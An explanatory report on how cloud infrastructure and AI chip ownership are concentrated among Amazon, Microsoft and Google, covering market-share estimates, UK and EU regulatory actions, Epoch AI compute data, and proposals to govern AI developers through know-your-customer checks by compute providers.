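# The Concentration of Cloud and AI Computing at Amazon, Microsoft and Google

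## How much of the cloud market Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over the internet. A bank or a start-up pays a provider for the processing power, storage and networking it uses, and the provider builds and runs the data centers. In the most basic form, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw computing and runs software it chooses. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds ready-made parts such as databases, or tools for training and running AI models. Market researchers count IaaS and PaaS together as "cloud infrastructure services". They usually leave out software as a service (SaaS), which consists of finished applications that people use in a browser, such as email or accounting programs.

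Three US companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, received about 61% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon opened the market about 20 years ago with what is now Amazon Web Services (AWS). Microsoft sells its cloud as Azure, and Google sells Google Cloud. The three also own a large part of the world's AI chips. Some researchers and governments want cloud companies to help enforce rules on AI. Whether that could work depends partly on how concentrated the market is, and published percentages do not all measure the same thing.

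The amount of investment required explains much of the concentration. Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, and Google's parent, Alphabet, expects $195–205 billion, according to 장 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] AI에 클라우드 판 '흔들'…구글·MS 맹추격에 아마존 1위 수성 '비상'*, a ZDNet Korea report. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion between July and September. Not all of this goes into the cloud, but data centers and AI chips drive the increase. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, was minus $42 billion over twelve months, a shortfall few potential rivals could sustain.

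Customers also tend to stay with their cloud provider. *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), from the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes two obstacles: providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out of their clouds, and running applications across several clouds is technically hard. AI may make customers more likely to stay. AWS chief executive Matt Garman argues that "customers want their AI to run close to their data and applications", and that AWS already holds most of those data and applications (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). He has an interest in saying so, but the European Commission had made a similar argument a few months earlier.

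### What Synergy Research Group counts

The market shares that news reports cite most often come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm now owned by TechInsights. Every quarter, after most of the big providers have published their earnings, Synergy estimates how much customers paid for cloud infrastructure services. According to TechInsights' *Cloud Infrastructure Services*, the estimates cover more than 120 providers and include revenue from IaaS, PaaS and hosted private cloud, which is computing that a provider runs for a single customer. They include generative AI services of these kinds but exclude SaaS. They also exclude computing that a company uses for itself, such as when Google trains its own AI models in its own data centers, because it brings in no revenue.

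Synergy also evidently reduces the companies' reported revenue to fit its definition of the market before it calculates their shares. For the third quarter of 2026, the three companies reported cloud revenue of $46 billion, $33.2 billion and $30.7 billion. Together that is 65% of Synergy's $168 billion market, but Synergy puts their combined share at 61%.

Higher totals of 67% and 68% are also reported for the three firms, but these are shares of public cloud only, which excludes hosted private cloud. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* (2025) gives them 67% of public cloud, while its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives them 63% of the whole market for the same quarter. The 68% comes from Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* and covers the end of 2025. CRN's *Cloud Market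 Share Q2 2026* applies 67% to the whole market, but the three shares it lists add up to 63%, which is also the total 장 gives for that quarter.

The table gives Synergy's estimates for the whole market. The older rows draw on Synergy Research Group's *AI Helps to Stabilize Quarterly Cloud Market Growth Rate* (2023) and TelecomTV's *Cloud services sector surges, fuelled by AI*. The 2026 rows draw on CRN, including *Cloud Market Share Q1 2026* and Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026), and on ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026).

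| Quarter | Market, $ billion | Growth on a year earlier | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | 68 | 18% | – | – | – | 61% |
| Q3 2024 | 83.8 | 23% | – | – | – | 62% |
| Q3 2025 | 106.9 | 28% | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% |
| Q4 2025 | 119.1 | 30% | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% |
| Q1 2026 | 129 | 35% | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% |
| Q2 2026 | 143 | 43% | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% |
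| Q3 2026 | 168 | 55% | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

(Shares are rounded, so they do not always add up to the total.)

Amazon's share has been falling for years, from a little over 32% in 2021 to 30% in the second quarter of 2025. It has lost four more points since then, two of them in the latest quarter. Google has gained three points in a year. Microsoft's share has hardly changed, although its older figures are hard to compare with the new ones because Synergy Research Group changed its treatment of the company in 2024, according to a footnote in its *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*. That may be why some summaries still use an outdated split that gives Azure as much as 24%, AWS 30% and Google 12 or 13%.

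The last column, the three firms' joint share, matters most for concentration. It rose slowly between 2023 and 2025, then fell in one quarter to its level of three years earlier. ServerNews links the fall to Oracle and the neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. One quarter is weak evidence of a lasting decline, and the three firms are still well ahead of their competitors. Google, in third place, has four times the share of Oracle or Alibaba, which have 4% each.

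### Why other researchers get other totals

Cloud market estimates from Canalys, which seem to have continued under the name Omdia, have long been close to those of its rival Synergy. IEEE ComSoc's *Strong growth for global cloud infrastructure spending by hyperscalers and enterprise customers* cites Canalys's estimate that the market was $49.4 billion in the third quarter of 2021, with AWS holding 32% and Azure 21%. For the third quarter of 2025, Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Hits $102.6 Billion* reported growth of 25%, while Synergy reported a market of $106.9 billion and growth of 28%.

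The totals differ by only 4%, and Synergy's inclusion of hosted private cloud could account for some of that. The estimates for Google differ by more than rounding can explain. Omdia gave it 11%, or about $11.3 billion, and Synergy gave it 13%, or about $13.9 billion. Google Cloud reported $15.2 billion for the quarter, but Capacity Media's *Tech giants' clouds drive market growth of 37%* notes that its revenue covers collaboration tools as well as infrastructure. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the two firms disagree about how much of Google's revenue to exclude.

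Gartner's total for the cloud market is much larger than Synergy's, almost entirely because it includes software as a service (SaaS). IEEE ComSoc's *Canalys & Gartner* cites a Gartner forecast of $723.4 billion for worldwide spending on public cloud services in 2025, while Synergy counted $419 billion for that year. Without the $299.1 billion for SaaS, Gartner's total is $424 billion, within about 1% of Synergy's. The match is partly luck, since Gartner's figure is a forecast and its remaining categories are not quite the same as Synergy's. IDC, another large research firm, also includes software in its public cloud total. A company's "share of the cloud" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which total was used.

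### Growth since generative AI

The cloud market was slowing before generative AI. Canalys measured growth of 35% in late 2021, and Synergy measured 18% in the third quarter of 2023. By then, quarterly spending had been $10–11 billion higher than a year earlier for five quarters in a row. Synergy saw the first signs that generative AI was helping the market that quarter. Growth then picked up in each of the next 12 quarters. In the third quarter of 2026, customers spent about $60 billion more than a year earlier, and the market had doubled in two years.

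Some of the cloud market's growth comes from direct demand for AI computing. Revenue from rented graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, was growing by more than 200% a year in late 2025, and revenue from cloud services specific to generative AI grew by 165% in the year to mid-2026. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, gives equal weight to indirect demand, because AI features make ordinary cloud products more useful and customers buy more of them. Synergy's published figures do not cleanly separate the two effects.

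In the third quarter of 2026 AWS grew by 39%, up from 20% a year before, while Azure grew by 48% and Google Cloud by 103%. Limited supply held the companies back. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that demand was rising as fast as new capacity arrived, 장 reports. Microsoft had delays in getting AI computing, and Google began renting capacity from outside companies. When supply is short, quarterly market share partly reflects which companies got data centers running in time, and is a weaker guide than usual to which provider customers prefer.

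How can a company grow by 39% and lose ground? A share changes with the company's growth relative to the market's:

new share = old share × (1 + firm's growth) / (1 + market's growth)

The market grew by 55% over the year, so any firm that grew more slowly lost share. AWS grew by 39%, which took its share from 29% to 26% (29% × 1.39 / 1.55). Microsoft grew by 48%, and its share fell from 20% to 19% (20% × 1.48 / 1.55). Both calculated shares match Synergy's figures.

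For Google, the formula gives 13% × 2.03 / 1.55, or 17%, but Synergy reports 16%. Rounding could explain the gap only if Google's true share a year earlier was below 12.6%, near the bottom of the range that rounds to 13%. That is hard to reconcile with the three firms' 63% total for that quarter, because AWS and Microsoft would both have had to be near the top of their own rounding ranges.

A better explanation is that Google now sells AI hardware as well as renting it out. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has begun to sell whole TPU systems for customers to install in their own data centers. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, calling those sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Google Cloud's reported revenue includes them, but Synergy may well exclude them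 because selling a machine is not a cloud service. The dollar amounts are consistent with this. Synergy's 13% came to about $1.3 billion less than Google Cloud reported in the third quarter of 2025, and its 16% comes to about $3.8 billion less than the reported figure a year later, so revenue outside Synergy's definition has grown fast. If the revenue that Synergy does count grew by about 91% instead of 103%, the formula gives 16%.

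### How concentrated is that?

Competition authorities often measure a market's concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. It runs from close to zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives big firms far more weight than small ones.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. With Synergy's rounded shares for the third quarter of 2026, the three leaders contribute 26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293. Alibaba and Oracle add 16 each, and all the other firms that Haranas lists add about 33 between them, so the index for the worldwide cloud market is about 1,350. This is well below 1,800, the level above which a market is highly concentrated under the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission's 2023 merger guidelines. The three leaders alone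 contributed 1,410 a year earlier, so the market has become slightly less concentrated.

This offers little reassurance, because "worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure services" is not a market in the legal sense. Regulators ask which suppliers a particular group of customers could realistically use. Synergy's total includes China Mobile, Baidu and Tencent, which are of little use to a British hospital looking for an alternative to Azure. It also combines services that cannot replace one another, such as a managed database and a cluster of AI chips.

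The cloud industry is moderately concentrated when measured worldwide but highly concentrated in the UK. ARY News' *Microsoft faces second major UK investigation* gives AWS and Microsoft around 30–40% each of UK cloud services such as processing and storage, and Google 5–10%. Those three shares alone bring the index to 1,825 at the low end of the ranges and 3,300 at the high end.

### What regulators in the UK and the EU have found

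Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, estimated that AWS and Microsoft together held 70–80% of the UK cloud infrastructure market in 2022. In October 2023 it referred the market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) over egress fees, technical barriers to switching and discounts for customers who concentrate their spending on one provider.

The CMA finished its investigation in July 2025 and concluded that Amazon and Microsoft hold significant market power. It found that egress fees and the difficulty of making two clouds work together kept customers from switching providers or using several at once. Many businesses run Microsoft software in the cloud, and the CMA also found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of it than it charges Azure customers, which makes it more expensive to run on a rival's cloud. Both companies disputed the CMA's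 conclusions and described the market as competitive. Customers told the CMA that AWS and Microsoft bring them real benefits, and asked it to choose remedies that would preserve these.

The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding rules of conduct. On 31 March 2026, the CMA's board instead relied on pledges from the two companies. Both will waive egress fees for UK customers who switch provider, for at least 180 days, and lower the fees for customers who use several clouds at once. They will also sell direct connections to each other's data centers and to Google's.

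These pledges are non-binding, as Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation* notes. In The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, called the decision sensible and thought voluntary steps lowered the risk of unintended consequences, while Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned such promises are hard to enforce. The CMA wrote that their effect "remains to be seen", and it kept the option of formal action. By October, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it had decided that the two companies could do more. On 19 November it began collecting evidence from developers on two technical points that make it harder to work across clouds: how customers control access to their systems, and how they use Kubernetes, a common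 tool for running applications.

By March the CMA had seen no material progress on software licensing, and it took the issue up in a separate case on Microsoft's business software, such as Windows, the Office applications and database products. It opened the case on 14 May 2026, proposed on 16 October to give Microsoft strategic market status in that field, and published the responses to its proposal on 2 December. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets 13 February 2027 as the deadline for the final decision. Designation would not cover Azure as such, but it could still matter for the cloud because licensing of Microsoft's software on rival clouds is among the subjects the CMA has marked for possible further work, as EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports.

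The European Commission opened investigations of AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, a law that places special duties on "gatekeepers" between businesses and their customers. On 25 June 2026, it announced a preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers. According to 钛媒体's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查*, neither service meets the law's numerical thresholds for size. The Commission relied instead on their entrenched positions as the largest and second-largest clouds in the EU, on lock-in and on the cost of switching. It also said that many companies now choose a cloud for its AI tools, and that much of the new demand for AI stays with customers' existing providers. If that is right, the AI boom could strengthen the leaders' hold on existing customers even while newcomers take a growing share of world spending.

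A final decision has taken longer than planned. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) described a draft decision at the start of October. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) still cited a Reuters report that the designation was coming. Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply once the Commission adopts the decision.

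## Who owns the AI chips and who uses them

Cloud revenue is a poor measure of who holds the world's AI computing. Some of it pays for databases, storage and web hosting, which need no AI chips. It also leaves out chips that companies run for themselves. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has no cloud business but owns roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to Google Cloud. The other half goes to its AI lab, Google DeepMind, and to internal uses such as recommending content and choosing ads.

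Counting the chips is more direct. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, estimates how much AI computing power the largest companies own.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so Epoch AI uses chipmakers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have delivered. It then assigns the chips to owners. It assigns Google and Amazon the chips they design for themselves, and assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group.

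Nvidia's chips make up most of the total and are harder to assign to owners. Nvidia regularly tells investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the customers using analysts' estimates. Omdia, for example, estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's main AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI also checks the shares against capital spending, and it raised Meta's assumed share of Nvidia's sales from 11% to 13% because Meta's investment grew so fast in 2025.

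A share of Nvidia's revenue is not quite a share of its chips, because the biggest buyers pay less per chip. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, then each dollar buys them more chips than the average dollar does, by a factor of

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With *h* at one half and a discount of 5–10%, the large buyers get about 3–6% more chips for their money.

The last step is to convert different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as 0.66 of an H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3. As Epoch AI notes, rated speed doesn't reflect memory or software, so the unit works best for training AI models, where calculation speed is usually the limit.

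Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the model thousands of times with values drawn from plausible ranges. It publishes the median result and a range that covers 90% of the results. Epoch AI counts chips roughly when their makers book the sale, which can be months before the chips are switched on. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but probably only 12–16 million were running.

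### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its newsletter put the same share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the level is uncertain by several percentage points. As of the end of November 2026, the published series ended at the fourth quarter of 2025.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together own an estimated 11 million H100-equivalents, about 55% of the world total of 20 million. With Meta and Oracle, they own 71% of the total, or 14.2 million. Subtracting Meta's 2.3 million and roughly 0.9 million for Oracle leaves 11 million. The Oracle figure is based on Epoch AI's assumptions, under which Oracle bought about 5% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024 and 7–8% in 2025.

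| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft and Amazon together | about 6 (calculated) | 30% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11–12% |
| Oracle | about 0.9 (calculated) | 4–5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 1 | just over 5% |
| All others | about 3.4 (calculated) | 17% |

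In the same quarter, the three companies had a larger share of cloud spending (63%) than of AI chips. Google was third in cloud revenue but first in AI chips. The Herfindahl index for AI chip ownership is about 1,300, close to the figure for the worldwide cloud market.

Neoclouds probably own most of the chips in the last row. Some of those chips are no longer with their official buyers, because smugglers took an estimated 0.3–1.6 million H100-equivalents to China in 2024 and 2025.

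Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the quarter to October 2026, or 56% of the total, while neoclouds and AI labs bought $47.5 billion, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). The five largest companies owned about 60% of all Nvidia computing power at the end of 2025. If Nvidia's categories match Epoch AI's, the five companies' share may have fallen slightly in 2026.

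### What custom chips change

Google leads because of its custom chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns almost 4 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The rest of Google's chips total about 1 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than CoreWeave's fleet.

Amazon is well behind Google in custom AI chips. It had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equivalent to about 0.9 million Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia still supplies most of its AI computing. Epoch AI leaves Microsoft's Maia and Meta's custom chips out of its count because both companies produce far fewer than Google and Amazon. Analysts see Amazon as further along than Microsoft in selling AI chips to outside customers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom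 AI Silicon Strategies*.

Custom chips make their owners less dependent on Nvidia, but even Google still needs Nvidia's chips. By August 2024 it had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, worth about $15 billion. Many cloud customers prefer Nvidia's chips, and one industry analyst says Google cannot get enough TPUs to fill its data centers. Google also relies on another chip company, Broadcom, to help design the TPUs and to supply them. Across all owners, Nvidia's chips account for about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents.

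Nvidia supports smaller cloud companies, called neoclouds, so that the hyperscalers do not dominate demand for its chips. It has invested in some neoclouds, and its support helps them get hardware they could not design themselves. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, argues that Nvidia is now undermining this strategy by tightening the financing it offers them. The share of Nvidia's data center revenue from neoclouds and AI labs fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in a quarter, but a change this small could have other causes.

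### Who uses the chips

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent almost all their computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

| AI developer | Million H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range |
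|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. A separate calculation from its cloud bill of about $16 billion gives nearly the same estimate, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic depends heavily on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. This competitor's estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reported cloud bill, which was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less by using Amazon's and Google's custom chips. The range for Google DeepMind is wide because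 Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

The five middle estimates add up to 6.1 million. That is 38% of the world's running capacity if 16 million were running, or about half if installation takes longer and only 12 million were. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller AI developers, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics.

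OpenAI and Anthropic own few AI chips but could soon use most of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers what would happen if the two companies together started with 20% of the world's total and both growth rates continued. Their share would grow by a third each year and reach about 80% within five years.

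### Contracts between AI developers and cloud companies

OpenAI used to depend mainly on Microsoft for computing. By 2025 it was also renting from Oracle and CoreWeave, and it signed contracts with Google that year and with Amazon in February 2026. Oracle supplies OpenAI from a site in Abilene, Texas, which had about 510,000 H100-equivalents by March 2026. OpenAI received 20% of Microsoft's revenue from hosting OpenAI's models until the two companies renegotiated their partnership in April, and it now receives none.

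Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon and Google. Amazon built an $11 billion site in Indiana for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, which runs largely on Trainium2 chips (S&P Global, 2025). In April 2026, Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of capacity and added CoreWeave as a supplier. It then agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its total cloud bill for 2025.

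Anthropic is also starting to buy chips. It has ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, which planned to deliver 1 gigawatt of them in 2026. Epoch AI converts this to roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If the deliveries go to plan, Anthropic will own more computing power than it used in total at the end of 2025.

Some of these suppliers also invest in AI developers. Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission found that these three partnerships gave the cloud companies a right to share in the developers' revenue and some rights of consultation and control, and required the developers to spend much of the invested money on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch providers, give cloud companies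 access to sensitive information, and affect other firms' access to computing and skilled engineers.

Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have each spread their purchases over at least four suppliers, which makes it easier for them to bargain with any one company. But Amazon and Google now supply both developers, so the new contracts have done less to reduce their dependence on the largest clouds as a group.

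### The cost of keeping up

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested more than $210 billion of capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). Microsoft expects to invest $170 billion over the full year and Meta $135–145 billion. Together, the four companies plan to invest $720–740 billion, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google accounting for about four-fifths of it. CoreWeave, by far the largest neocloud, planned to invest $30–35 billion in 2026, around a seventh of what Amazon planned. The comparison is rough because Amazon also spends heavily on warehouses.

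Even the largest companies cannot pay for this growth out of their earnings indefinitely. Epoch AI found that capital spending at the four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, was growing by about 23% (The Decoder, *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*). It projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The projection only extends past trends and does not consider how much revenue the new data centers will earn.

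Amazon's free cash flow is already negative, and Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares. Neoclouds have always relied on outside money, so the big companies are losing one advantage over them. But the big companies can still raise far more, and all except Oracle hold large cash reserves.

### Are challengers loosening the concentration?

Newer sellers are gaining share in the cloud market. In the third quarter of 2026, Oracle had 4% of cloud infrastructure spending, SpaceX 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each, according to Haranas. SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy Research Group's top ten for the first time. Synergy's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* reports that nine neoclouds were among the 40 largest providers by the second quarter.

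However, these companies are not all independent alternatives to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers, and Google rents from SpaceX. The challengers also depend on one another. SpaceX's 3% share is worth about $5 billion a quarter, and its contract with Anthropic, which is also on the list of challengers, is worth up to $3.75 billion a quarter. Anthropic could therefore provide about three-quarters of SpaceX's cloud revenue. Oracle's largest cloud customer is OpenAI.

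When one company rents computing from another to serve its customers, the same money can be counted as revenue twice. Suppose a business pays Anthropic $100 to use its Claude models, and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 for the computing. Anthropic and Amazon together record $160 of revenue, although the business spent only $100. Something similar happens when customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic records the full price as revenue, then pays Amazon for the computing and gives it a share of the proceeds.

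It is unclear how much of this overlap Synergy removes. Synergy evidently leaves out most of Anthropic's revenue, since a 2% share is worth about $3.4 billion a quarter, and by May Anthropic was reportedly earning at a rate of nearly $45 billion a year, or about $11 billion a quarter. Even so, part of the $3.4 billion must go to the companies that own the chips.

OpenAI has about 1% of the market, and together with Anthropic it has about 3%. By a rough calculation, excluding their sales would raise the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google from 61% to 63% (61 / 0.97), the same as a year earlier. However, crediting revenue to the owners of the chips would also take some away from Microsoft, because part of its cloud revenue comes from machines that neoclouds own.

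The strongest evidence that the challengers can compete is the hardware they own. Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI together had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as many as Meta. Keeping that position will be expensive. John Dinsdale of Synergy expects many of the newcomers to find profitability "a huge challenge" and predicts consolidation among them.

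## The proposal to regulate AI through cloud providers

Some researchers want governments to regulate AI through cloud providers, partly because there are only a few large ones to deal with. AI developers need enormous amounts of computing, and cloud providers already know who their customers are and how much they buy. A government could therefore require the providers to check on the developers.

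### A know-your-customer scheme for computing

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) began with a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but the controls did not cover remote use. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent them from a US cloud provider, which had no duty to verify the company's identity.

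A bill in Congress proposed to ban such rentals. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because US companies would lose business and Chinese customers would be pushed toward suppliers outside US oversight. They also thought cloud access was easier to control than hardware. A cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time, but an exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold.

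Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme modelled on the rules that require banks to verify their customers, find out who ultimately owns them and report suspicious activity. The duties would apply only above a threshold of total computing, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications). They suggested starting at the level of leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that level. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could track each customer's total and set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

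The provider would verify the company's registration, its directors, and anyone who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it. It would ask what the computing was for and monitor whether usage matched the answer. It would keep records of the customers it had supplied or refused, and report those that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs would include appearing on a sanctions list, unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and requesting far more computing than leading models need.

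A new unit in the US Commerce Department would design the scheme with industry and enforce it. Egan and Heim wanted real penalties because US banks had largely ignored their own reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 fine on the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. They also suggested spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers.

### Why regulators might work through cloud companies

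*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expands this customer check into a general method of enforcing AI rules. Governments mostly rely on what AI developers report about themselves, and developers may have reasons to hide things. Training an advanced model takes a cluster of tens of thousands of chips. Few companies can build clusters that large, so many developers rent them, and each supplier typically serves several developers. The paper argues that a regulator could reach all of a supplier's developers through that one company, and could tell from their use of computing which of them deserve attention.

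Governments already enforce rules through private companies. Airlines and banks check customers' identities, keep records and refuse some passengers or transactions. There are far fewer companies able to host advanced AI than there are banks.

The paper gives compute providers four roles, and judges some of them much easier to carry out than others:

| Role | Example | Could providers do it in 2024? |
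|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protecting a trained model from theft | Yes against opportunistic attackers, no against well-funded experts |
| Record keeping | Keeping usage records that help investigators trace who built a harmful system | Yes, and they already keep many such records |
| Verifying | Checking a developer's claim that it trained several small models instead of one large one | Probably, for a customer's identity and the type and size of large jobs |
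| Enforcing | Withholding computing for a large training run until the developer has notified the government | Yes for cutting off a customer, no for blocking a particular model |

Record keeping requires little of a provider beyond storing information, which the government might see only with a warrant. Enforcement gives the provider power over its customers' business, so Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when it may refuse service, and a process for appeals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that providers around the world be required to deny large-scale computing to anyone unverified, as part of a system that could pause AI development.

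### What a provider can learn without reading customer data

A provider can learn who the customer is, how much computing it used and, less reliably, what kind of job it ran. Names and payment details are easy to collect, but a determined customer can conceal its identity with a shell company or forged documents. Heim and colleagues reply that so few customers buy computing on this scale that providers can afford to investigate each one thoroughly, as banks do with risky clients.

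The amount of computing follows from a simple formula:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. An Nvidia H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training and runs at half the chip's 8-bit speed. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, and uses them at 40% of their rated speed:

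50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 million ≈ 10^26 operations

Executive Order 14110, a US order of 2023 that has since been revoked, set a reporting threshold for training runs based on the number of operations. A cloud provider can calculate a customer's total operations from the number of chips and the rental time, which it knows from its bills, and from utilization, which it can estimate or measure. This total is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have divided the time among several. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total. If a developer ran one training job on 50,000 chips at each of three providers in turn, each provider might supply only a third of the operations but would still see 50,000 chips working at once.

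Providers can look at patterns in power use and network traffic to tell whether a customer is training a model or using a finished one. Large training runs tend to keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside world. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that identified AI jobs with 95% accuracy, but in such tests researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. More recently, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reported 97% accuracy in distinguishing training, use of finished models and non-AI work from the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip. This would be harder in a data center running thousands of chips for many customers.

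Without looking at a customer's code or data, a provider cannot verify which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. This limit is serious because a carefully tested model and an untested one can produce the same bill. "Confidential computing", which runs code in a sealed part of a chip, might eventually help by certifying a chosen fact, such as that a test took place, without revealing anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that measurements backed by hardware would give regulators more confidence that a usage report came from the chips in question.

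Two years after the original proposal, Ansari reached a similar view of which measures are ready in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). He rates billing records as usable now and job classification as usable where customers cooperate. He considers KYC to need some engineering but no fundamental research. The main weakness of billing records, in his view, is that each provider holds only its own, and nobody combines them or covers computing outside the cloud.

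### Privacy and the US constitution

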